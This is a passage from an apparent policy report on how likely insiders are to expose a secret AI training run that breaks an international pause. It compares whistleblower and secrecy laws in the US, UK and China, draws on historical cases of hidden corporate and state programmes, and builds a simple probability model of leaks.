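4. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, she can approach the committees herself. She must first notify the agency head, through the inspector general, and follow the head's instructions on security.

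A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress in about three weeks, which would be fast enough to matter even in a short pause.

But the complaint must meet the definition of an urgent concern, which includes a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity but excludes "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". A president who had decided to break the pause might well call that a policy decision. In 2019 Justice Department lawyers concluded that a complaint about President Trump's call with a foreign leader was not an urgent concern, partly because the president is not a member of the intelligence community. The complaint reached Congress anyway after the inspector general told the committees that it existed. Congress has since given inspectors general the sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

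To use this route, the engineer also has to work for an employer that is part of the intelligence community. In a recent case, an employee of a defence contractor tried it, but the inspector general ruled that the company did not qualify and referred the complaint elsewhere. If the secret run belonged to a military research office, its staff would have to go to a different inspector general and follow different rules.

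The 1998 law created a way to complain but did not forbid retaliation. In 2012, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which bans reprisals against intelligence employees who use the approved channels, including reprisals that affect their security clearances. Congress wrote most of these protections into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018.

But these rules don't allow intelligence staff to sue, whereas covered employees in California can. An inspector general who finds a reprisal can only recommend a remedy, which the agency head must consider but can reject. An employee who loses can ask for an outside review panel, whose advice the agency can also reject. DeVine notes that the protections do not cover disclosures of classified information to the press or a foreign government.

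### How well the channels were working in 2026

The intelligence community's inspector general received seven urgent-concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and sent none to Congress (*Semiannual Report*, 2026). Three did not meet the definition of an urgent concern, two came from people who were not eligible, one person withdrew, and one case was still open. Some of these decisions look reasonable, since one complaint was essentially a personal employment dispute.

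The figures on reprisals are more worrying. The office completed six investigations into alleged retaliation and found partial support for the claim in one. Four of the six have case numbers from 2023, so those employees probably waited at least two years for an answer. Twenty-eight requests for an outside review panel were still under evaluation.

According to the report, the inspector general has a legal right of direct access to everything, including compartments, but no technical means of opening most agencies' records. The office often has to ask for them through staff who may be "closely associated with or even led by subjects" of the investigation. If the engineer reported the run, the inspector general might have to ask the run's managers for the logs.

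A complaint can be slow to reach Congress when it concerns the person in charge. In May 2025 an intelligence employee complained about Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence. Congressional leaders saw the complaint on 2 February 2026, about nine months later. According to a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026), the inspector general attributed the delay partly to Gabbard's statement that nobody had told her she had to issue security guidance. Three weeks after the leaders saw the complaint, she had still not given the employee that guidance. Her office also refused to show Congress the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential.

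Gabbard's office denied holding up the complaint, as Klepper (2026) reported in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*. The complaint may also have had little merit, since an earlier inspector general had found one of its two allegations not credible, according to PBS NewsHour's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*. But the law requires guidance even when the inspector general does not believe the complaint, so that Congress can judge for itself.

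Inspectors general have also become easier to intimidate. President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). Christopher Fox, the inspector general who handled the complaint in 2026, is a former Gabbard aide, according to *Tulsi Gabbard's hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* from the Freedom of the Press Foundation. That doesn't prove he treated the complaint unfairly, but an employee might hesitate to bring him a complaint about the director.

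### Everyone on the list works for the same government

Even if every channel worked, the engineer could report only to people inside the government that was breaking the pause. Her supervisor, the agency head and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) all answer to the president who ordered the run, and the president can fire the inspectors general. The DNI can stop an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect "vital national security interests", but must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

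The committees are more independent. They can demand briefings, hold closed hearings and try to cut off the money. But some of their members might support the run, and a few congressional leaders might have known about it from the start.

The list includes neither the other country, which the breach harms, nor any international body. The engineer's report could reach them lawfully only if someone with authority chose to pass it on or make it public. Congress offers one unusual route, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in its proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. A senator who learned of the run could do the same, but would risk losing access to secrets and being disciplined by colleagues. The engineer could not count on finding a willing senator.

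### Britain

British law is stricter than American law about what intelligence staff can say, but the penalty for telling a newspaper is lower. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a current or former member of the intelligence services commits a crime by disclosing any information about their intelligence work without authority. Prosecutors don't have to show that the disclosure was damaging, as they must for most other officials. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

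David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and argued that he had acted in the public interest. In *R v Shayler* (2002) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the Official Secrets Act 1989 contains no such defence. It found this compatible with the right to free expression because Shayler could have taken his concerns to senior officials, the police or ministers, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. He received a six-month prison sentence.

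The ruling relies on the internal routes being good enough, but they would be of little use to an officer whose ministers had ordered the secret run. The Lords left open whether a defendant could ever plead necessity, the defence that they broke the law to prevent something worse. Katharine Gun, a translator at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, planned to use that defence after leaking a memo about spying on diplomats before the Iraq war. Prosecutors dropped her case in 2004, so no jury considered the defence.

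The National Security Act 2023 replaced Britain's older spying laws but left the 1989 Act in place. Under the 2023 Act, a person can be jailed for life for disclosing protected information on behalf of a foreign power, or to benefit one, if they know, or ought to know, that their purpose is prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests. An officer who told a treaty partner about a broken pause might argue that honouring the treaty was in Britain's interests, but British courts generally let the government decide what those interests are. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate concerns, but the government included neither in the 2023 Act.

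### China

A Chinese engineer would have even fewer options. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, restricts foreign travel for people who handle secrets, and limits their travel and employment for a period after they leave the job. It also introduced rules for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. If anyone disputes whether something is a state secret, the secrecy authorities decide.

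The revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect in July 2023, extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents and data "related to national security and interests". Investigators can search electronic devices and stop suspects leaving the country. Citizens must report suspected espionage, so if the engineer confided in a colleague, the colleague would have a legal duty to report it.

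Under China's Criminal Law, an official who discloses state secrets faces up to seven years in prison. Illegally providing secrets to anyone outside mainland China, even someone who is not a spy, normally carries five to ten years. The sentence can be life if the circumstances are especially serious, and the law allows the death penalty in the gravest cases. In 2015 a court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu, who was 71, to seven years for sending an internal Communist Party document to a Chinese-language news outlet abroad. An appeal court reduced this to five years, and the authorities let her serve it outside prison because of her health.

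The engineer could complain to the Party's discipline inspectors, and Chinese law makes it a crime for officials to retaliate against people who report wrongdoing. Such a complaint can work against a corrupt manager, but probably not against a programme that the Party leadership has approved. The Party also controls the domestic press, which would not publish the story.

### The case for secrecy law

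Secrecy laws protect people as well as governments. In the 1980s Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the names of the agency's Soviet sources, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten of them. An insider with better motives can also do harm without realising it, because she sees only her own part of the programme. A log that seems to show only the date of a training run might reveal where the chips are, or how another agency monitors a rival's data centres.

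Preventing theft is an especially strong argument for secrecy in AI. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run or improve the model without paying to train it. If a rival stole them during a pause, it could continue from where the other side had stopped. The same rules keep an engineer from copying files for either a reporter or a spy.

Supporters also argue that the elected president and Congress should decide what stays secret, rather than the engineer, whom nobody elected. Millions of Americans hold clearances, and if each could release whatever they sincerely thought the public should know, the government could keep very few secrets. A public-interest defence could also help real spies, who would have every reason to claim it.

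Critics reply that governments classify far too much. Erwin Griswold, who argued in the Supreme Court in 1971 that newspapers should not publish the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. The democratic argument is also weaker when voters don't know what their government is doing, because they cannot judge a president for breaking an agreement they believe the president is keeping.

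The legal scholar Yochai Benkler has proposed a defence only for people who reasonably believe they are exposing serious government wrongdoing and who take care to limit the harm. Canada already has a narrow version for some officials who disclose a crime by someone carrying out government duties. They must normally try internal channels and a review body first. Breaking an international pause might not be a crime, so Canada's defence might not cover officials who disclose it.

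As with a company's trade secrets, the case for keeping a forbidden training run's existence secret is much weaker than the case for protecting weights, technical methods or the names of sources. But the Espionage Act makes no exception for disclosing that the run exists.

### Company and state deterrents compared

The table compares the four kinds of insider. It assumes that the person has not obtained permission to speak.

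| | AI company employee in California | US intelligence official | UK intelligence officer | Chinese official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Loss of job and unvested shares, or a lawsuit; prison only in unusual cases, such as trade-secret theft | Up to 10 years per count; up to life, or rarely death, for telling a foreign government | Up to 2 years; up to life if they act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one | Up to 7 years; up to life, or death in the gravest cases, for telling anyone abroad |
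| Lawful outside recipient | State attorney general or a federal agency | None outside the US government | None outside official channels | None outside the state and the Party |
| Available defence | Reasonable belief that the company broke the law or, for some safety staff, posed a catastrophic danger | No public-interest defence; can argue that the information was not closely held or could not do damage | No public-interest defence; can argue that they did not know the information concerned intelligence work; necessity is untested | No public-interest defence; can dispute that the information was secret, but the secrecy authorities decide |

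The American official also has more trouble getting legal advice than a company employee, who can describe the whole problem to any lawyer in confidence. The official would commit a crime by telling a lawyer without the right clearance about the training run, and even a lawyer with clearance needs the government's permission to hear about the compartment that covers it.

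## How often have insiders exposed hidden programmes in companies and in states?

The best-known cases don't clearly show that state secrets last longer than company secrets, even though officials risk prison for exposing a secret and company employees mostly risk money. Volkswagen hid its emissions cheating for about nine years and cigarette companies hid what they knew for about forty, whereas Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from United Nations (UN) inspectors for only four. But the states often had to keep far more people quiet, and their programmes were less likely to stop when an insider spoke.

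### Why Volkswagen's engineers kept quiet

Volkswagen (VW) is the closest company parallel to covert defection, because it told regulators it was obeying the rules while secretly breaking them. From 2006 its engineers developed software that recognised an official emissions test. The car cleaned its exhaust properly during the test but did much less on the road, where it sometimes emitted 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. VW admitted all this in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice. According to ProPublica, prosecutors have identified more than 40 people who took part, at three VW brands and the supplier Bosch.

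Some of them objected early. In autumn 2006 junior engineers took their concerns to the supervisor in charge of engine development, who told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2008 a member of the certification team at Audi, one of the three brands, wrote to a manager that the software was "indefensible". In 2012 engineers suspected that cars were breaking down because the software sometimes stayed in test mode on the road. They explained this with a document to two senior supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document. The engineers then made the cheat more precise by having the software check whether the driver was turning the steering wheel, which nobody does on a test bench.

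There is no public record of anyone at VW telling a regulator or a reporter during those years. The engineers had recognised the violation and reported it to someone who could stop it, but that person wanted it to continue. Most of them then seem to have given up.

Outsiders then found the problem by measuring emissions. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars, and two of them, both VWs, had emissions far above the limit. California's air regulator spent more than a year asking why, and VW's staff gave it false explanations. In July 2015 the regulator refused to approve the next year's models. On 19 August a VW engineer abandoned the script that supervisors had approved and told the regulator that the cars behaved differently during tests. An insider confirmed the cheating, but only after outsiders had found the discrepancy and the regulator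 was withholding an approval that VW badly wanted.

About 40 engineers then deleted files when they heard that a legal order to preserve them was coming. But IndustryWeek's *VW* reported that around 50 employees came forward to VW's internal inquiry that autumn, after the company promised them no repercussions. Fear had probably kept some of them silent, though talking was also much easier once the secret had been exposed.

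Many of the people who knew the secret had helped create it. An American judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the software from the start, to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, who had lied to regulators near the end, got seven years. In 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and gave two of them prison terms (Euronews, 2025). An engineer who confessed in 2012 would have had to admit to years of wrongdoing. If breaking the pause were a crime, the thirty researchers on a secret training run could face the same problem, and it would get worse the longer they waited.

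The VW case is an encouraging example of outside testing, but anyone could buy a VW and drive it with measuring equipment in the boot. Outsiders can't test an AI model this way if it never leaves the laboratory.

### Who spoke at Theranos and in the tobacco industry

Employees of Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, exposed its secret much faster. The company began selling tests to the public in 2013 and said its Edison machine could run a wide range of them on a few drops of blood. But the machine could run only a handful, and staff ran the other tests on conventional equipment or sent them elsewhere. In NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'*, Tyler Shultz, who joined soon after college, called this an "open secret" inside the company.

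Shultz complained to New York State's regulators under an alias. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory for six months, took her concerns to colleagues, managers, an executive and a board member, who all rebuffed her, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. She resigned, and in 2015 wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. The Irish Times reported that her letter led to a surprise inspection, after which Theranos closed its labs. The agency had found that the laboratory's practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety" (Fortune, 2016).

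Cheung and Shultz also spoke to John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal, as did a colleague, Adam Rosendorff. Carreyrou told NPR that he couldn't have broken the story without all three, and that having Cheung and Shultz corroborate it was critical. Three employees who independently describe the same machine are much harder to dismiss than one disgruntled employee.

After Shultz talked, Theranos accused him of leaking trade secrets, sent lawyers to press him for the names of other whistleblowers and hired private investigators to follow him. He and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees, according to the broadcaster KQED. His grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the company's board and at first refused to believe him.

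Cheung and Shultz differed from VW's engineers in several ways that may explain why they spoke up. They were new to their careers, whereas Liang had worked for VW for 34 years. They also had not designed the deception, and they could see that a wrong result might harm a patient. These are guesses from two companies, but they suggest that an AI company would be unwise to put recent graduates on a secret training run, and would probably choose experienced people who believed in the project.

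The cigarette companies kept their secrets for decades, even though hundreds of scientists, executives and lawyers must have known at least some of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that a federal judge found in 2006 that the companies had deceived the American public for more than 50 years. The judge found that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep smokers addicted.

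Merrell Williams, a clerk, and Jeffrey Wigand, a dismissed executive, were two of the people who did most to expose the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Williams copied thousands of pages about the company at a law office in Louisville. The New York Times ran long articles about them in June 1994, according to Muckraker Farm's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996), which consists of extracts from a magazine profile. Wigand was the company's vice president of research until it fired him in March 1993. It then sued him for telling a colleague about his separation agreement, and he settled by signing a lifelong confidentiality agreement, according to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*.

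Despite his confidentiality agreement, Wigand met secretly with the head of the Food and Drug Administration to explain how companies made nicotine stronger, and he testified for states suing the industry. The television programme 60 Minutes interviewed him, but in November 1995 the network's top lawyer made it drop the story. The journalism magazine AJR reported that she feared a multimillion-dollar lawsuit for interfering with the agreement. The programme broadcast the interview only in February 1996, after a newspaper had published his testimony. The agreement therefore delayed the story even though Wigand was willing to break it.

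The industry dropped its legal claims against Wigand as part of a settlement in June 1997, according to PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco*. By then he had gone from a job paying $300,000 a year to teaching high-school science.

### How much corporate fraud do employees reveal?

These three cases are famous partly because they are dramatic, so they cannot show how often employees expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees brought about 17% of them to light. A 2007 draft put the employees' share at 19%, ahead of industry regulators (16%), the media and auditors (14% each) and the SEC (6%). In both versions, outsiders and other kinds of insider revealed over four-fifths of the frauds.

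Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The payments did not appear to produce more frivolous lawsuits. Without a payment, speaking out seems likely to leave employees worse off, since 82% of the employees publicly named as whistleblowers said their employers had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

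All these percentages leave out undiscovered frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares former clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed in 2002, with other companies. The former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, which made any existing fraud more likely to emerge. The paper estimates that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. It describes its estimate of the hidden share as a lower bound, so the proportion discovered could be even smaller.

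If employees reveal 17% of the frauds that come to light, and only a third of frauds come to light, then employees reveal about 6% of all frauds (0.17 × 0.33 ≈ 0.06). This figure is rough because the two studies cover different sets of companies. It also excludes cases in which an employee complained internally and the company quietly stopped the fraud.

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey of fraud examiners by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), gives a more hopeful picture. It covers 2,402 cases from around the world. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of them, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed about 24% of the frauds. A typical fraud lasted 12 months. At organisations with a formal reporting channel it lasted 11 months, compared with 17 at those without one.

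But most of these frauds were crimes against the employer, such as theft or fake invoices, which managers usually want to hear about. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor. An engineer who discovers a secret training run may find that her supervisor is in charge of it. The 17% figure is therefore a better guide to a broken pause, though top management will not have approved all of those frauds either.

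### The Soviet Union's hidden biological weapons

There are no comparable statistics for secret state programmes, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the most relevant, because the government secretly expanded work that it had promised to stop. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons and came into force in 1975. Around the same time, the Soviet government was building up Biopreparat, which was presented as a civilian biotechnology organisation and eventually employed roughly 30,000 people.

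Many of those people did not know what they were working on. Officials gave staff cover stories about vaccines and defensive research, and divided the work so that few could see all of it. Even senior scientists who knew the programme made weapons often believed the United States was secretly doing the same, which gave them much less reason to expose it.

Outsiders had some physical evidence. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. As with VW's road tests, outsiders had noticed an effect but could not prove its cause. But they could not inspect the site, and they could not put pressure on the Soviet government by withholding permission to sell a product, as regulators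 could with VW.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty came into force. He told British intelligence about the scale of the programme and its work on antibiotic-resistant plague. The British and American governments raised this privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, but did not tell the public, partly because they wanted his wider reforms to succeed. Soviet officials let foreign experts visit several sites in January 1991, but obstructed and misled them.

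Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, was one of the officials who helped with the deception. In December 1991 he toured American sites and found no sign of the weapons programme he had expected. He left for the United States the next year and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to stop. But Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the United States has since accused it of keeping an offensive programme.

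Pasechnik's defection mattered a great deal, but it did not end the violation by itself. The Soviet Union then collapsed, and Yeltsin had less reason to protect its secrets. Without other pressures, Gorbachev might have kept denying everything.

### Insiders who went to the newspapers

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, told the Russian public about another Soviet programme, which had secretly developed the Novichok nerve agents since the early 1970s. His job included checking whether foreign spies could detect traces of the work outside his Moscow institute. As Russia negotiated a treaty banning chemical weapons, he became convinced that its government meant to keep the new agents. His first article, in October 1991, attracted little attention. A second, written with another chemist and published in September 1992, led to his arrest.

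Prosecutors charged Mirzayanov with revealing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994 after protests from scientists and foreign governments. His timing was lucky, because a Soviet newspaper would not have printed his article a few years earlier, and Russia in 2026 would probably not let him go. His warning did not get rid of the weapon, and the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals did not cover Novichoks until after attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

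Mordechai Vanunu's case shows how much proof an insider may need. He was a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear site, where about 150 of the 2,700 staff could enter the underground plant that made plutonium for weapons. After losing his job in 1985, he brought about 60 photographs of the site to the Sunday Times in London. The newspaper had nuclear experts question him and study the pictures before it published his account in October 1986. Foreign governments already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, but his evidence suggested it had many more than they thought.

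Those checks took weeks, and Vanunu grew impatient and contacted a rival paper, which ridiculed him. An Israeli agent then persuaded him to travel to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and shipped him to Israel. He was already a prisoner when the Sunday Times published his story. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he did not expose a breach of it. The plant kept operating, and Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

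### Iraq's chicken farm and Iran's enrichment plant

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to declare its weapons of mass destruction and destroy them under the supervision of UN inspectors. It denied having made biological weapons. By 1995 the inspectors had traced purchases of far more material for growing bacteria than Iraq's hospitals could use. On 1 July that year, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons.

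In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Before he could tell the inspectors much, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Iraqi officials took the inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes held more than half a million pages of weapons documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Saddam's government seems to have been as worried about what Kamel might say as about what he did say. Inspectors supervised the destruction of Iraq's main biological weapons plant the following year. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised safety, and gunmen killed him within days.

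A government might also admit to a secret AI project if it feared that a senior defector would reveal it. But Iraq was under exceptional pressure. It had lost a war, faced severe sanctions, and already had inspectors in the country who could follow up each admission.

It is less clear whether an insider exposed Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. An exiled opposition group revealed the site at a Washington press conference in August 2002, about two years after construction began. The group said it had sources inside Iran. American officials said they already knew about Natanz, and some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence gave the group the information. The group wrongly described the site as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Outside analysts identified it correctly a few months later, with the help of satellite images.

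International inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and found centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran argued that its agreement did not yet require it to declare the plant, though the inspectors later found that it had failed to declare nuclear material. Iran suspended enrichment at the end of 2003 but resumed in 2006. A secret data centre, like Natanz, would be large enough for satellites to see. Analysts found Natanz easier to interpret after someone had told them where to look.

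### When only a rival finds out

A secret programme can leak to another government years before the public learns of it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know its purpose. The American public learned about the bomb on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. By then, Joseph Stalin had known about the project for years because several of its scientists and technicians were Soviet spies.

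Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and committed communist, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, who was 19 when he first approached the Soviets, later said that he feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. His motive was similar to that of an insider who thinks one country should not race ahead in AI, although neither he nor Fuchs was exposing a broken agreement. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and served nine years in prison. The United States never prosecuted Hall, because the main evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that it did not want to reveal, and the public learned of his spying only in the 1990s.

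Stalin used the spies' information to copy the bomb, not to protest against the project, and the Soviet Union tested its version in 1949. A state that learned of a rival's secret training run might likewise prefer to steal the methods or start its own run. Even if it wanted to enforce the pause, it might keep quiet for months to protect its source. News of a secret violation could therefore reach the party best placed to respond and still have no visible effect.

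### Insiders who invent things

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped build biological weapons laboratories inside lorries. The Americans gave him the codename Curveball. German officials did not let American intelligence officers question him, but passed on about 100 reports based on his interviews. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, cited his claims at the UN as an eyewitness account, and the United States invaded Iraq the next month.

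No such laboratories existed. In 2011 al-Janabi admitted to the Guardian that he had made them up because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. German officials and some CIA officers had doubted his reliability. Days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors also visited a site al-Janabi had described and found a solid wall where the lorries were supposed to have driven in. But officials who already believed that Iraq had such weapons gave these problems too little weight.

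American officials made the opposite mistake with Hussein Kamel. In August 1995 he told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War, which turned out to be essentially true. Before the 2003 invasion, officials cited his defection as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding weapons, but rarely mentioned that he had said the stocks were destroyed.

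False reports could be a serious problem for an AI pause even if they were rare. In an invented example, one project in twenty is cheating, each cheating project has a 20% chance of producing a true report, and each honest one has a 1% chance of producing a false report. Among 2,000 projects, the 100 cheats would produce about 20 true reports and the 1,900 honest projects about 19 false ones, so a report would be only slightly more likely to be true than false. With odds like these, a government would want to check an insider's claim before abandoning an agreement.

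False reports can hurt companies too, but they are easier to test than false reports about states. A regulator with the power to inspect could compare an engineer's story with the company's logs, just as inspectors could check Theranos's laboratory. A state accused of running a secret project can refuse to let inspectors in, and might do so even if the accusation is false, to protect other secrets.

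### Companies and states compared

The table compares the cases. It omits the Manhattan Project because that programme did not break an agreement or hide wrongdoing. The number of informed people is a rough estimate where it is uncertain.

| Case | Informed people | How long it stayed hidden | Who revealed it, and to whom | What happened to them | Did the activity stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
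| Volkswagen | More than 40 | About 9 years | Outside researchers, then one engineer to a regulator | No publicly known punishment | Yes |
| Theranos | Dozens | About 2 years | Junior staff, to regulators and a newspaper | Legal threats, surveillance and large legal bills | Yes |
| Tobacco industry | Hundreds | About 40 years | A clerk and a dismissed executive, to the press, a regulator and courts | Lawsuits; the executive lost his career | Slowly and partly |
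| Biopreparat | Probably thousands | 14 years from foreign governments, 17 from the public | Two senior scientists, to British and American intelligence | New lives abroad | Officially, in 1992 |
| Novichok | Probably hundreds | About 20 years | A chemist, to Russian newspapers | Arrest and trial, then release | No |
| Dimona | About 150 in the underground plant | About 20 years, though governments suspected it | A technician, to a British newspaper | Kidnapping and 18 years in prison | No |
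| Iraq's biological weapons | Probably hundreds | About 4 years after Iraq had to declare them | UN inspectors, then a defector whose flight prompted admissions | Killed after returning | Yes, under UN supervision |
| Natanz | Unknown | About 2 years | An exile group with unclear sources, to the press | Unknown | For about 2 years |

Companies and states differed most clearly in what happened after exposure. American authorities could inspect Theranos's laboratory and refuse to approve VW's cars, and both companies soon gave in. Israel and Russia faced no authority with that kind of power. Iraq did, because it had been defeated in the war, and its programme is the only one of the five state programmes that outsiders physically dismantled.

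State insiders also had to do more to be heard. Pasechnik, Alibek, Kamel and Vanunu all left their countries, and Mirzayanov could publish at home only because the Soviet system was collapsing. The company insiders had a hard time, but they could approach a regulator or a reporter without emigrating. This supports the idea that a company pause would be easier to police than a state one, although VW's engineers had the same options and did not use them.

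The comparison is weaker evidence of how likely an insider is to speak. Biopreparat kept a secret among thousands of people for as long as a typical company might keep one among dozens, which suggests that each person who knew was less likely to talk. But nobody knows how many of its staff understood that they were breaking a treaty. If cover stories fooled nearly all of them, fear of punishment may have had little to do with their silence.

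The fastest of these exposures took about two years, so the record is more relevant to a pause of several years than to one of six weeks. During a long pause, more staff would leave, fall out with their managers or change their minds.

The cases are few, but a bigger problem is that the record leaves out programmes that never came to light, just as it does with AI companies' secrets. If South Africa's government had kept quiet about its nuclear weapons, for example, historians might still be arguing about whether they existed. It built six bombs and dismantled them before it revealed the programme in 1993. Perhaps a thousand people had worked on it over the years. Foreign governments strongly suspected that the programme existed, and a South African naval officer had spied for the Soviet Union, but no insider gave the public a full account before the president did.

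Intelligence services also handled much of the evidence from state programmes. They chose which parts of Pasechnik's story to release and when, and may have used an exile group to reveal what they knew about Natanz. Some insiders who gave valuable reports may still be secret, which would make insiders look less useful than they are. Other supposed insiders may have been cover for intercepted messages or satellite images, which would have the opposite effect.

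Most of these insiders also worked before employers could monitor staff as closely as they do now. Vanunu carried a camera into Dimona, and Williams took documents out of a law office to copy them. But an engineer today can contact a reporter on another continent within seconds, which Pasechnik could not do from Leningrad.

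## How likely is a covert AI project to leak?

Whether a secret project leaks depends on how many people know about it, how willing each of them is to talk, and how long they have to keep quiet. A short formula combining the three shows how much difference each one makes, and how much outsiders can learn from hearing nothing. It can't predict whether a particular project will leak, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into it.

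### The formula

Suppose 100 people know about a forbidden training run, and each has a 2% chance of disclosing it in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that everyone stays quiet for the year is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance that at least one person talks is therefore about 87%.

In symbols, N is the number of informed staff, h is the yearly chance that each of them discloses the secret, and T is the number of years. The expected number of disclosures is N × h × T. When h is small, the chance of at least one disclosure is very close to:

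1 − exp(−NhT)

Here exp(−NhT) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −NhT. In the example NhT is 2, so the formula gives 86%, almost the same as the exact answer. Because the three numbers are multiplied together, halving the team lowers the risk of a leak as much as halving the time or everyone's willingness to talk.

N excludes people who couldn't recognise the breach, such as an electrician who wires the servers. It includes former members of the project, because they still know the secret. If a team of 20 replaces five members a year, 30 people will know the secret after two years. Most of the people who might talk are probably employees. In at least 90% of the cases examined in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault.

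### Grimes's estimate of how often people talk

The best-known attempt to estimate h is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes. He wanted to show that someone would long ago have exposed a huge conspiracy, such as a faked Moon landing. He assumed that conspirators generally try to keep the secret, that each leaks independently, and that a single leak exposes everything. He left out the possibility of outsiders discovering the secret for themselves.

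Grimes took three real secrets that insiders had exposed, assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated how often each person must leak for that to be true.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance that each person leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | About 1 in 240,000 |
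| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | About 1 in 240,000 |
| Unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | About 1 in 4,100 |

These rates are low largely because of whom Grimes counted. For PRISM he used the NSA's entire staff, though he accepted that far fewer people would have known about it. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggested that the real number might have been in the hundreds or even tens. If it was 300, the same calculation gives a leak rate 100 times higher, about 1 in 2,400. Grimes overcounted on purpose, to make his estimate as favourable as possible to people who believe in large conspiracies. That makes sense for his argument about the Moon landing, but it makes his figures a poor guide to how often people who know a secret leak it.

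Another bias could make the rates too high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only exposed secrets, and that nobody can know how many others have survived. Grimes admits that this could inflate his estimate but thinks his generous estimates of how many people were involved more than offset it. He may be right, but he can't show it without knowing about the secrets that nobody has exposed. Hagen also doubts that the three cases belong together. For example, the Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so they were hiding the truth from their patients much more than from other doctors.

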